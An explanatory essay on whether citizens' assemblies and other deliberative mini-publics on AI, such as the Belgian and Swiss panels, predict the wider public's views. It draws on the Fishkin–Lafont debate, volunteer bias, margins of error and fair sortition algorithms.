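# Do the views of deliberative mini-publics predict the wider public's views on AI?

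## What a deliberative mini-public is and how AI became its subject

A deliberative mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Governments, charities and companies have convened such groups on electoral law, abortion, climate policy, the site of a hospital and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence. A few dozen people, sometimes a few hundred, stand in for a country of millions, and almost no one else hears the experts or joins the discussion. There is not much evidence on whether these groups' judgements about AI predict the wider public's views.

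### From the lottery to the vote

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI shows how a deliberative mini-public works. In the first half of 2024 Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, and its foreign ministry used the occasion to bring 60 Belgians together for three weekends between February and April. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) describes the organisers' method in its report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

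The organisers chose the members in two draws, a procedure practitioners call a civic lottery. They first posted 16,200 letters to addresses picked at random from a commercial list of three million, and 1,170 people (7.2%) volunteered. They then drew 60 of the volunteers, using targets for language, region, age, sex, origin and socioeconomic situation. They wanted a third of the members to be between 16 and 25, more than that group's share of the population, because many people that age were about to vote in a European election for the first time. They also sent half of the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. Each member received 320 euros, and parents of young children got childcare. These measures widen the mix of members, but the second draw can only pick from people who answered the letter, and it doesn't balance their opinions of AI.

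Members then enter the learning phase, in which they typically hear from and question experts and affected groups. The Belgian organisers started with demonstrations of 15 AI applications in health, defence, job placement and other fields. They left out an opening lecture on what AI is because they thought it would frame the debate in advance. Experts answered the members' questions the next day. The members then talked in small groups, which rotated among themes the members had chosen. The groups had facilitators, whose role is to give everyone a turn and keep their own views out of the discussion. On the last weekend, other experts commented on the drafts.

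The members finished by voting on nine key messages, among them that AI should help workers without replacing them and that a human being should stay "in the loop". All nine passed almost unanimously, but this is not equivalent to 95% support in an opinion poll, because the organisers asked whether members agreed to put each message in the report to the Belgian government and Europe, not whether they agreed with the message itself. A member might vote yes because the group had worked hard on the text, or because one doubtful clause was not worth arguing over. One man had no objection to the content of the "human in the loop" message but abstained because he felt he had had little chance to take part.

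### Assemblies, juries, Deliberative Polls and online votes

Other formats produce other kinds of results, some easier than others to compare with public opinion. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public of roughly 40 to 200 people that meets over several days and writes recommendations. The first met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider a new electoral system for the province. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people and in less time. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center, who developed it in the United States in 1971, favoured 12 to 24 jurors.

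In a Deliberative Poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then fill in the same questionnaire again. They don't write a joint text. The results are percentages from before and after the process, which a researcher can compare directly with an ordinary survey. To compare an assembly's recommendations with a survey, someone first has to turn them into survey questions, which can lose much of their content.

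Typical sizes differ a lot. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that keeps a large database of these bodies. The averages are based on cases the OECD had collected by 2020, only six of which were citizens' assemblies.

| Format | Participants | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
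|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1.6 | Less than a week | Survey answers and how they changed |

Organisers use the names loosely. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of how they worked. The Snohomish County Civic Assembly, the subject of Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, was also a jury by size and length. It brought together 29 randomly selected residents of the Washington state county for about 40 hours in spring 2026 to advise on AI in the county administration. The "stakeholder assembly" behind the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* was even less like a citizens' assembly. It gathered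 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public for a day. Such a meeting may give excellent advice, but there is no particular reason to expect it to mirror the population.

Large online voting exercises differ from mini-publics because they have no learning phase or facilitated discussion. On Polis, an open-source platform, people write short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups voters with similar answers. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation on Polis in 2024, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), and the AI company Anthropic used Polis to gather rules for a chatbot in its Collective Constitutional AI project. Such exercises collect people's first answers rather than their considered opinions, meaning what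 they think after balanced information and discussion. If anyone with the link can vote, 18,000 voters may also be less like the population than 60 people chosen by a careful lottery.

### AI on the agenda

Mini-publics have long discussed technology. Denmark, Norway and several other countries have used the consensus conference, in which about 16 people meet over four days, for questions about new technology, the environment and health. Climate has since become one of the main topics worldwide, and digital technology is now gaining ground (Petit and Oleart, *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, 2026). The number of mini-publics has also grown quickly. Česnulaitytė had 289 cases to work with in 2020, and the OECD database held more than 600 by its last update (OECD, 2023).

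Mini-publics on AI vary widely in size and funding. In Britain the campaign group Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI in November 2023. Its 12 members followed public events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. (The group is now interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance.) Belgium's 60-member panel met a few months later, and the EPFL AI Center ran an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. In Germany an assembly of 80 people on public services with AI had eight days of meetings planned between April and June 2026, according to the notice *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. AI companies have also funded deliberation, mostly online, where it is cheaper to bring together people from several countries. Meta, the owner of Facebook,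 funded a forum on AI chatbots in 2023.

Sponsors give different reasons for holding mini-publics on AI. The University of Edinburgh wants the British government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, arguing that public input hasn't kept up with the technology. It cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI. NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, has a narrower purpose. Its committees can weigh clinical evidence, but they must also judge which trade-offs are acceptable and what is fair, so NICE wants to know the values of the society it serves. It plans a public dialogue on AI in health and care, partly to learn how views develop when people have time to reflect. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes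 a far more ambitious role for a citizens' assembly. It would be "representative of humanity's diversity", independent of both governments and AI companies, and able to slow the development of the most powerful systems.

### Speaking for the public

The more power a mini-public has, the more it matters whom it can claim to speak for. Supporters usually base this claim on random selection. A pollster can estimate a whole country's opinion from a thousand people because they were chosen at random. Supporters extend this reasoning to mini-publics, arguing that a group drawn by lot is a small copy of the citizenry, so the citizenry would conclude whatever the group concludes after study. There is also a practical motive for the claim, since few ministers or journalists have much use for the opinions of 60 people unless they reflect those of a wider public.

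In Belgium, the organisers, the members and the government all presented the panel's views as those of the wider public. The organisers introduced the nine messages as reflecting "the current perception of AI among Belgian citizens". The members wrote in their preface that their vision "accurately reflects the attitudes of all citizens toward AI". The Belgian Foreign Ministry's web page *Citizen's panel on AI issues* describes a report that "reflects the various aspirations of the Belgian population". In Press Club Brussels' press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency concluded that some distance remained between "the concerns of citizens" and the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology.

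The organisers were more careful about their own numbers. They gave the panel the same questionnaire at the start and at the end, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union wrote of these scores that "we cannot generalise these figures". That caution is right, and it seems to apply equally to the messages, which the same people wrote over the same three weekends. The scores also count against the claim about "current perception". Even if the 60 had perfectly represented Belgian opinion in February, they could hardly have done so in April, after their average trust in AI had risen by more than a point.

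Such claims matter because others act on them. About 150 randomly selected EU citizens discussed topics including AI and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democratic life. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, and The Brussels Times ran the headline *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. An AI company that rewrites its chatbot's rules after a forum can likewise tell users and regulators that the public chose the new rules. If the wider public would have chosen something else, the government or company is relying on a public mandate it does not have.

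Petit and Oleart, who observed the Belgian panel in person, think it was a case of citizenwashing, in which a public body gains the look of popular support for a policy it already had. They report that the organisers worried about how critical of AI the members were in the early sessions and changed the selection of experts for the last one to "re-balance" it. They add that the more than 40 experts included no trade unions or digital-rights groups. Their argument that the results largely matched existing EU policy is weaker. The members called AI monopolies unsustainable in the long run and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining, which a technology company would not obviously have wanted. Two observers also cannot know what the members would have written after hearing from other people. The change of experts matters more to anyone who wants to treat the panel as a forecast of informed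 opinion, because trust in AI rose over those same weekends and nobody can now say how much of the rise was due to the choice of speakers.

### What a 70% vote can and cannot tell a minister

A phrase like "citizens want" can answer three different questions. To distinguish them, suppose a government convenes an assembly of 100 people on the use of AI in hiring. After four weekends, 70 of them vote for a rule that no employer may reject an applicant on an AI system's recommendation unless a person has looked at the file. In the same week, a good opinion poll finds that 45% of the public supports the rule. The minister has to decide how to interpret the 25-point gap.

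If she wants to know what people think now, she can learn that from the poll. The assembly would mislead her, because it has a large majority that doesn't exist among the public. Chance in selecting the members is unlikely to explain the difference. If 45% of the public support the rule, support in a purely random sample of 100 people will be within about 10 points of that figure about 19 times out of 20.

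The minister may instead want to know what people would think if they had the members' time and information. The gap between the final vote and the poll can't show this by itself, because the members have deliberated and the public has not. Perhaps 45 of the 100 members supported the rule on the first morning, and deliberation added a net 25. The public might then move in much the same way, given the same four weekends. Or perhaps 68 supported it on the first morning, because people already uneasy about AI were keener to answer the invitation letter. Deliberation then added a net 2, and the 70% mostly reflects who took part. The final vote and the poll are the same in both cases, so the minister can't tell which one happened unless somebody asked the members for their views before they began. Even in the first case, a different set of experts might have led the members to a different view.

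Or she may want to know whether the public would accept the rule once it takes effect, meaning they would be willing to live with it even if they disagreed. The 45% does not settle that either. Some of the other 55% will have no opinion or dislike the rule only mildly. Some might come to accept it on hearing that 100 people much like themselves had studied the matter for four weekends, while others might question those people's right to decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, objects that mini-publics require everyone else to defer blindly to the participants. Acceptance in the invented country could be 65% or 40%, and the minister could not work it out from the assembly's vote and the poll. She would have to tell a sample of the public about the assembly and its verdict, then ask whether they would accept the rule.

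## Deciding what the mini-public is supposed to predict

The minister has a 70% assembly vote and a 45% poll result on AI in hiring. To judge whether the assembly predicted public opinion well, she first needs to decide what it was meant to predict. That could be present opinion, informed opinion, acceptance or the result of a referendum. Some theorists instead treat the assembly as a source of advice that other people have reason to trust, and make no forecast. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

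| Claim about the assembly | Applied to the hiring rule | Evidence that tests it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows what the public thinks now | About 70% support the rule today | An ordinary poll, same question, same week | Support far from 70%, such as the 45% here |
| It shows what the public would think after deliberating | About 70% would support the rule after four weekends of study | Members' views before they began; a comparison group; more assemblies drawn from the same public | Equally well-run assemblies that end far from 70% |
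| It shows what the public will vote for | The rule would win a referendum | A referendum | Defeat |
| It shows what the public will accept | Most people would live with the rule, including many who dislike it | A survey that describes the assembly and its verdict, then asks about acceptance | Most people refuse to live with it |
| It gives advice the public can trust | The vote and the reasons for it deserve attention, whatever the polls show | Records of who chose the members and experts, and of what they said | Hidden influence, one-sided evidence, or members who can't explain their vote |

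The Belgian organisers made the claim about present opinion for their panel. It is the easiest claim to test, and the poll in the example refutes it. The closest thing to a poll inside a mini-public is a questionnaire that members fill in before they read or hear anything.

### What the public would think

James Fishkin claims that the final percentages in his Deliberative Polls represent what the public would think if it could deliberate. He reasons that if a random sample gave roughly the public's answers to the first questionnaire, everyone else would have moved in much the same way under the same conditions. Junius (2023), in *From representative to represented mini-publics*, calls this an inferential argument. The claim is counterfactual. Nobody has observed the opinion it infers, because millions of people have not spent several days studying the question.

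In Fishkin's own example, the Japanese government was considering in 2011 whether to replace a pension system in which current workers pay for current pensioners with one in which each worker invests in a personal fund. Close to 70% of the public supported personal funds in early polls, as did 69% of participants when they arrived at the Deliberative Poll. After deliberating, 29% of participants supported them. On Fishkin's account, the early polls correctly measured people's impressions of an idea with an appealing logic, before most of them had thought about bearing the investment risk themselves.

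A forecast from a mini-public can be more or less exact. Fishkin and Luskin, replying to a critic, claim only that this kind of deliberation is relevant to what one might hope for in a public that learned, thought and talked more. That is much weaker than saying that 29% of Japanese adults would have backed personal funds. A minister could accept the weaker claim and take the direction of change seriously, but still put little faith in the final figure.

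For the hiring rule, the forecast depends on the members' answers on the first morning. If 45 of the 100 supported the rule then, the final 70% is a reasonable estimate of informed public opinion. If 68 did, the minister should add only the two points gained in deliberation to the public's 45%, which gives an estimate of 47%. (This is rough, because a group that already leans heavily one way has less room to move further.)

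An ordinary poll can't refute the counterfactual claim, because it interviews people who haven't attended the four weekends, and the claim is about what they would say if they had. Even a result of 20% would be compatible with it. A result of 70% wouldn't confirm it either, since some of those supporters might stop supporting the rule after hearing what it would cost. A poll can show whether the members started out with the same opinions as everyone else, which is one part of the argument. If they didn't, the minister loses her reason for believing the forecast, but the forecast could still be right, since the public might end up at 70% for other reasons.

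If a mini-public is supposed to predict what the public would think if it were informed, supporters can dismiss any unwelcome poll because the respondents were uninformed. The claim therefore needs another test that it could fail. The most direct one is to convene several assemblies from the same public, with equally balanced experts, and see whether they agree. If support for a proposal ends at 70% in one assembly and 40% in another, and chance can't explain the difference, the public may have no single informed opinion to predict, but several possible ones that depend on who spoke and what the members happened to discuss.

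### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Cristina Lafont (2017) argues against letting mini-publics make binding decisions, so her complaint is about power more than accuracy. She grants Fishkin, for the sake of argument, that random selection works and that the members' first opinions mirror the public's. The members then spend days with experts and with each other, and many change their minds, sometimes drastically. The organisers want this, because if nobody's views ever moved, a regular poll would do. But the members' new opinions no longer mirror those of the people outside. Lafont takes up a point from the political scientist John Parkinson, that the members have become more like experts on the issue than like ordinary citizens. Defenders of mini-publics want a group that is both just like the public and better informed, and she thinks that is impossible.

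Lafont points to disagreement within the group to answer a possible defence that the members still show each outsider what she would have concluded in their place. Thirty of the 100 members voted against the hiring rule after hearing the same experts for as long as the other 70. An outsider who knows only the totals can't tell which side she would have joined. Lafont writes that people can sensibly trust an organisation that shares their values, but that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty relief can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce's opposite advice. A truly representative group includes people who share Oxfam's values and people who share the Chamber's.

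The outsider could read the evidence and work out which side she agrees with, but then she is trusting herself and no longer needs the assembly's verdict. If she follows the 70 without reading it, her deference is blind in Lafont's sense, because she has no reason to expect their decision to match the one she would have reached. Lafont concludes that members who claim to be the voice of the people after deliberating are usurping that voice, and that their resemblance to everyone else at the start makes this harder to notice.

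Defenders could stop claiming that assemblies resemble the public and argue only that they make better decisions, but Lafont thinks this argument has implications they would reject. If quality is what counts, specialists will often do better than laypeople with a few days' training. Organisers might also get better decisions by adding well-informed foreigners, or by excluding biased citizens, as courts do in jury selection. And if uninformed opinion deserves no special hearing, it is hard to see why uninformed people should vote.

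None of this shows that Fishkin's forecast is wrong. Lafont accepts that a well-run Deliberative Poll reflects what most citizens would think if they were informed and had time to consider the question. But she denies that it tells any particular citizen what that citizen would think, or that it gives the members authority over people who actually think something else.

### How far the replies succeed

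Fishkin answers that deference needn't be blind, because a good Deliberative Poll shows why opinion moved. In Japan, opinion moved against personal funds because they would have left each worker to bear the risk, and people who hadn't attended could consider that reason too. He also asks critics to imagine a jury that voted once before the trial and again after it. Nobody would convict on the basis of the first vote. Since a government has to follow some collective judgement, he sees no reason to prefer the majority that existed before people had thought about the matter.

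The point about reasons seems right, though it works by reducing the need to defer to the assembly. Someone who changes her mind after hearing about the investment risk has been persuaded, which is what Lafont wants. The jury comparison is a weaker answer to Lafont. It shows that the later vote is better informed, which she never disputed. But a jury gets its authority from the legal system, and an assembly doesn't acquire the same authority by studying hard. The minister can also publish the assembly's reasons and wait to see whether the 45% grows, instead of picking one of the two majorities.

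An outsider can look beyond the final majority to how many of the participants who began with her opinion changed their minds. In Japan, support for personal funds fell from 69% of participants to 29%, so at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters (58%) must have dropped their support. A Japanese citizen who favoured personal funds therefore had some reason to think she would probably have changed her mind too, provided that the participants who shared her view also shared her reasons for it. Lafont's claim that an outsider has nothing to go on is too strong for a case like this.

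The same calculation is less informative for the hiring rule. Suppose the members began where the public was, with 45 in favour and 55 not. By the end only 30 were not in favour, so at least 25 of the 55, or 45%, came to support it. An outsider who opposes the rule can't conclude from this that she would probably have changed sides. The true share could be higher, because some early supporters may have stopped supporting the rule, but the totals don't show whether any did. To show this, the organisers would have to publish how individual members' views changed, ideally broken down by their reasons and starting views.

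Hélène Landemore offers a different kind of reply in *Open Democracy*. As Mansbridge explains, the book separates democratic representation from elections, so people can represent others without having won any votes. Citizens chosen by lot represent the rest for a while, and the rest might be chosen another time. Landemore's phrase for this idea gave Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues (2022) the title of their symposium on the book, *Representing and Being Represented in Turn*. Her view partly answers a complaint that Junius repeats, that outsiders can neither authorise the members nor hold them to account.

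This may justify an assembly's authority, but it doesn't help the minister make a forecast. A fairly chosen representative can vote for something that most people would reject even after studying it. For most people, the "turn" is also only a chance of being chosen. In a country with ten million adults, an assembly of 100 that met with new members every month would need more than 8,000 years to include everyone once. Having many local assemblies would shorten the wait, but most people would still live under decisions that others had made.

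Fishkin's more ambitious answer to that last problem is Deliberation Day, which he proposed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. On this national holiday, the state would pay citizens to discuss public issues in local meetings. Fishkin now hopes to cut the cost by moving the discussions online with automated moderators. If nearly everyone took part, few people would be left to defer blindly, and nobody would need a sample to find out what an informed public thinks. No country has done this, and until one does, the proposal can't support the claims of an assembly of 100 people.

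### Why informed opinions may count for more, and still not bind anyone

People often hold opinions that work against their own aims. Someone who supports personal pension funds because she wants security in old age may be choosing the less secure system by mistake. Lafont gives the example of citizens who want both lower taxes and bigger public services. A government that follows such opinions exactly will disappoint the people who hold them. Informed opinions deserve more attention because acting on them is more likely to get people what they want.

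That argument is strongest where the public is wrong about a fact and much weaker where people disagree about what matters. Suppose the hiring assembly learned that human review catches many unfair rejections but makes recruitment slower and more expensive. This could correct someone who thought review added no delay or expense, but it wouldn't settle how much delay an employer should accept for the sake of fairness to applicants, and two well-informed people may never agree on that.

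Even a perfect forecast of informed opinion wouldn't amount to consent. A surgeon who is quite sure that a patient would agree to an operation if she read the leaflet has a good reason to give it to her, but he still has to ask her before operating. Lafont makes a similar point about politics when she asks whether the "counterfactual or the actual people" should rule. In her view, citizens govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under as their own, and nobody else can endorse those laws for them.

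Lafont also argues that a policy is open to backlash in practice when only a small group has settled the question. The philosopher Philip Pettit has suggested putting criminal sentencing under a commission that includes representatives of the public, out of reach of politicians who exploit anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that such politicians succeed only where the public hasn't made up its mind. She doubts that any amount of manipulation could bring back the death penalty in European countries where an overwhelming majority has settled against it. A hiring rule backed by 70 informed votes but doubted by the wider public would be open to the same backlash.

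Lafont would still use the assembly's result. Campaigners for the rule, a 45% minority, could tell the majority that a random group of citizens had heard both sides and come to support it, and could urge everyone else to consider the reasons. If the poll had also shown 70% support and the government had still refused to act, they could cite the assembly to rebut a minister who claimed that the public didn't understand the issue. If most people had never heard of AI in hiring, the assembly could show them what was at stake. Each of these uses opens a debate among the wider public instead of letting the minister treat the vote as settling the question.

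### What the public will vote for or live with

A referendum tests whether the public will vote for the assembly's proposal. Fishkin's claim is about what the public would support if it had deliberated, and most voters will not have. Lafont points out that if voters don't know about the assembly or its reasons, they will decide on their uninformed opinions and the benefit of the deliberation will be lost. The hiring rule could therefore lose by 55 to 45 even if 70% of the public would have supported it after four weekends of deliberation. That defeat would refute a prediction that the rule would pass, but it wouldn't refute Fishkin's claim. A win wouldn't prove his claim either, since the governing party might just have run a good campaign.

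A referendum doesn't measure acceptance either, since a voter may like the rule and still resent that 100 strangers had such a large say in it. To study acceptance, researchers have run experiments in which they tell people about a mini-public's decision and ask how legitimate it seems.

Both tests also depend on which version of the proposal reaches the public. Junius studied Agora, a small party that won a seat in the Brussels regional parliament in 2019 to put forward the recommendations of its own citizens' assembly. Its member of parliament had to abstain on almost anything the assembly hadn't addressed. Even with so little discretion, the member had to interpret the assembly's texts, adapt them to parliamentary habits and negotiate over them. The hiring rule could easily change on its way to the public too. If newspapers report that "citizens want humans in charge of hiring", a survey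 may find wide acceptance of that slogan, when the mini-public voted for a specific ban on rejecting applicants whose files nobody has looked at.

### Advice without a forecast

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens could use mini-publics as trusted proxies on questions they have no time to study. This role depends less on a mini-public's ability to predict what people would think. *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* argues that even the most attentive citizens can't engage knowledgeably with most of the collective decisions that affect them. They already rely on others for much of this work, often with little help in judging whom to trust. Someone voting in a referendum on AI in hiring might follow a mini-public's recommendation much as she follows a doctor's, without assuming that it predicts what she would conclude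 if she studied the question herself.

Lafont's objection also applies here, but only to part of the idea. She agrees that ordinary citizens chosen by lot are less likely than politicians or lobbyists to have hidden agendas or conflicts of interest. That is a good reason to believe what the members report having learned, for instance whether human reviewers catch bad recommendations. It's a weaker reason for an outsider to adopt their judgement about whether the extra cost is worth it, because she may not share the values of the 70 who thought so. A near-unanimous vote would ease this worry, and a vote of 52 to 48 would make it worse. At 70 to 30, the outsider should at least find out why the 30 disagreed.

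A poll cannot show that an assembly is untrustworthy, so the evidence has to come from how the organisers ran it. Ballangé (2024) proposes two conditions: the deliberations must be open to the public throughout, and the members must be able to justify the outcome to citizens who did not take part. Organisers must also keep special interests from unduly influencing the members. By that standard, the change of experts that Petit and Oleart report in Belgium counts against trusting the panel's advice, even if a later poll matched all nine of its messages.

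However, good procedure may not be enough to win trust. Ballangé (2025) argues in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis* that mini-publics depend on people's confidence in the political system that authorises and responds to them. If so, the citizens who most distrust the government will also be the hardest to convince that its assembly was honest. The minister could let them check for themselves by giving them the recordings, the list of experts and the 30 opposing members' reasons for voting no.

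## Checking whether the participants resemble the public

Using a mini-public to forecast informed public opinion depends on its members starting with roughly the same opinions as the public. But some kinds of people are more likely than others to drop out at every stage between the invitation and the first meeting. The 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland is a useful example because its organisers surveyed everyone who answered the invitation and published some of the differences between these respondents and the volunteers.

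### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

The AI Center of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The invitation letter asked people to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and, if they wished, to volunteer for four days of meetings. Of the 7,000 people invited, 734 (10.5%) answered, 177 (2.5%) said they were interested and available, and 40 took part.

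Some people are excluded before any invitations go out, because organisers can only invite people on their list. Spada and Peixoto (2025) warn in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that even government registers may miss immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. The Swiss list was probably about as good as such lists get. The Belgian panel's commercial list covered three million people in a country of more than 11 million, so its gaps could be much larger.

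Nine out of ten people invited by the Swiss organisers did not reply. The organisers blame short deadlines and a technical subject, which may have discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI. The questionnaire was also online only, although the invitation came by post. The technical subject and the online questionnaire would both tend to exclude the people who use AI least. Of those who replied, 87% had used at least one AI tool in the past year, and the figure for the whole population may well be lower.

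Volunteer bias, the difference in views between people who agree to take part and people who don't, can grow again when organisers ask for four days of someone's time. Spada and Peixoto cite interviews by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, who found six kinds of reason for refusing. Some people had scheduling conflicts or were absorbed in private life. Others disliked public meetings, felt incapable of contributing to politics, were alienated from it, or thought mini-publics had no effect. People who are alienated from politics may also distrust the authorities that would regulate AI. If so, an assembly without them starts with a different mix of opinions from the public's.

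The Swiss organisers compared three groups:

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Participants (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically left (0–3 on a scale of 0–10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Politically right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates were more willing to volunteer than other respondents, and people on the right were much less willing. The organisers then chose participants by lottery, giving some volunteers better odds to bring the group closer to targets for age, sex, education and politics. This lowered the share of graduates to 37.5%, below their share in the survey. That could be an overcorrection, or right because the survey itself had too many graduates. The report gives no population figures that would show which.

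The percentages for the 40 members also look more precise than they are. The 8.1% on the right is three of the 37 who stated a position, and four would have matched the survey's share. Jura, a small canton, supplied eight members and Neuchâtel only three, which the organisers attribute partly to refusals and replacements.

None of these figures is about AI. The volunteers came from the survey respondents, so the organisers already had the opinions on AI of all 177 volunteers and all 40 participants. They could have shown whether the volunteers were more worried or more enthusiastic about AI than the other 557 respondents. That comparison would have directly tested attitudinal representativeness (how closely participants' opinions before deliberation match the public's), but the report gives the AI answers only for all 734 respondents combined.

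The last dropouts happen between the draw and the first meeting, which may be months apart. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at disproportionately high rates. Unless they are replaced, an assembly that met every target at the draw can miss several by its first meeting. Organisers often keep alternates ready, and Assos and colleagues propose choosing them by using past records to predict who will drop out.

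### The Swiss survey beside the Swiss proposals

The assembly's report refers to 20 proposals but numbers only 19. Readers can compare them with the survey answers from EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, which include the share of respondents who chose each policy priority.

| Subject | Survey of 734 | Assembly of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% want public authorities to regulate AI development strictly | A federal AI office; legislation and an independent audit body |
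| Cybercrime | 81% very or extremely concerned about malicious uses | A federal task force |
| Personal data | 68% put it among their top two priorities | Courses on data protection, in and out of school |
| Transparency | 90% want AI systems to tell users they are dealing with a machine | A label for works made by humans |
| Jobs | 59% very or extremely concerned; about 17% put it in their top two | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; money for retraining |
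| Uncontrolled AI | 63% very or extremely concerned; 40% put it in their top two | No separate proposal; the preamble asks for limits on autonomous decisions |
| Social life | No question | More funding for sport, the arts and local clubs |

(The 17% is a conversion from the published figure, 9.1% of all answers given.)

Survey respondents and the assembly agreed only loosely on regulation and cybercrime, since someone can want strict rules and see no need for a new federal office. They also seem to agree on transparency, but they addressed different issues. The survey question was whether machines should identify themselves, while the assembly wanted authors to be able to prove that their work was human. The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the recipients. EPFL's AI Center had convened the assembly, and its co-director lectured on both days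 of the first weekend. In the survey, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, but there was no question about funding.

The survey and the assembly differ most clearly on jobs, which were a low priority in the survey but one of the assembly's five main issues. This doesn't show that deliberation made the members care more about jobs, because survey respondents could choose only two priorities, and the members may already have been more worried about work than other people.

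To measure a change of opinion, the organisers would have had to ask the same people the same questions twice. They had participants' first answers from the survey, but the report doesn't describe a second round. After the four days, 39 participants filled in an exit questionnaire and reported, on average, a more favourable perception of AI. The report calls this shift statistically significant but doesn't say how it was measured. If the questionnaire asked participants to judge how far they had changed, their answers would depend on memory and perhaps on goodwill towards the hosts, whose neutrality they rated at 9.8 out of 11. The survey's 37% with a positive view of AI can't serve as the "before" figure, because it describes 734 people, most of whom never attended. The Belgian organisers repeated their questionnaire but reported no matching survey of the public.

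### How far chance alone can mislead

Even if everyone invited had accepted, a group of 40 would often differ from the public by chance. For a purely random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the public that holds a given opinion. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is widest when the public is evenly split, at about 15 percentage points either way for 40 people, 10 for 100 and 3.6 for 734.

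Spada and Peixoto consider a policy that 60% of the public supports. In a random group of 40 people, support before the first session could easily range from 45% to 75%. About one in eight such groups would have no majority for the policy. The median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 participants, and three quarters have fewer than 78. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the idea decades ago with a thousand participants in mind.

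These margins cover only chance error from random selection. In the Swiss survey, 70% of respondents wanted strict regulation. If only 60% of the people who didn't respond wanted it, the true figure for everyone invited would be 61%, and the survey would be off by nine points despite its margin of 3.6. Sending ten times as many letters would shrink the margin to about one point but wouldn't reduce the nine-point error.

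The formula also stops applying once the members start talking to each other, because their answers are no longer independent. Some organisers try to allow for the small number of members by requiring a supermajority. Several handbooks recommend a threshold of around 80%, on the grounds that even a 30-point error would still leave half the public in favour. A high threshold protects against an unlucky draw, but less well against volunteer bias, whose size is usually unknown.

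### How the lottery fills its quotas

Organisers try to correct some of the imbalance in the second draw by setting quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of members from each group. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person assembly in Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. It might also need 30 to 36 people with a college degree and 64 to 70 without one.

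Drawing names at random would rarely meet all these quotas at once. The older software chose people one at a time to fill the quotas, but it didn't guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of selection, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues offered a better method in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), and organisers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies when the paper came out. Their algorithm builds a collection of possible panels that each meet every quota, gives each panel a probability, and then draws one. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

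Suppose 400 people volunteer in Wisconsin, 300 of them graduates. If each volunteer had the same 25% chance of a place, the assembly would have about 75 graduates, but the quota allows at most 36. The algorithm would therefore seat 36 graduates, each with a 12% chance, and 64 non-graduates, each with a 64% chance. These chances are as equal as the quota allows.

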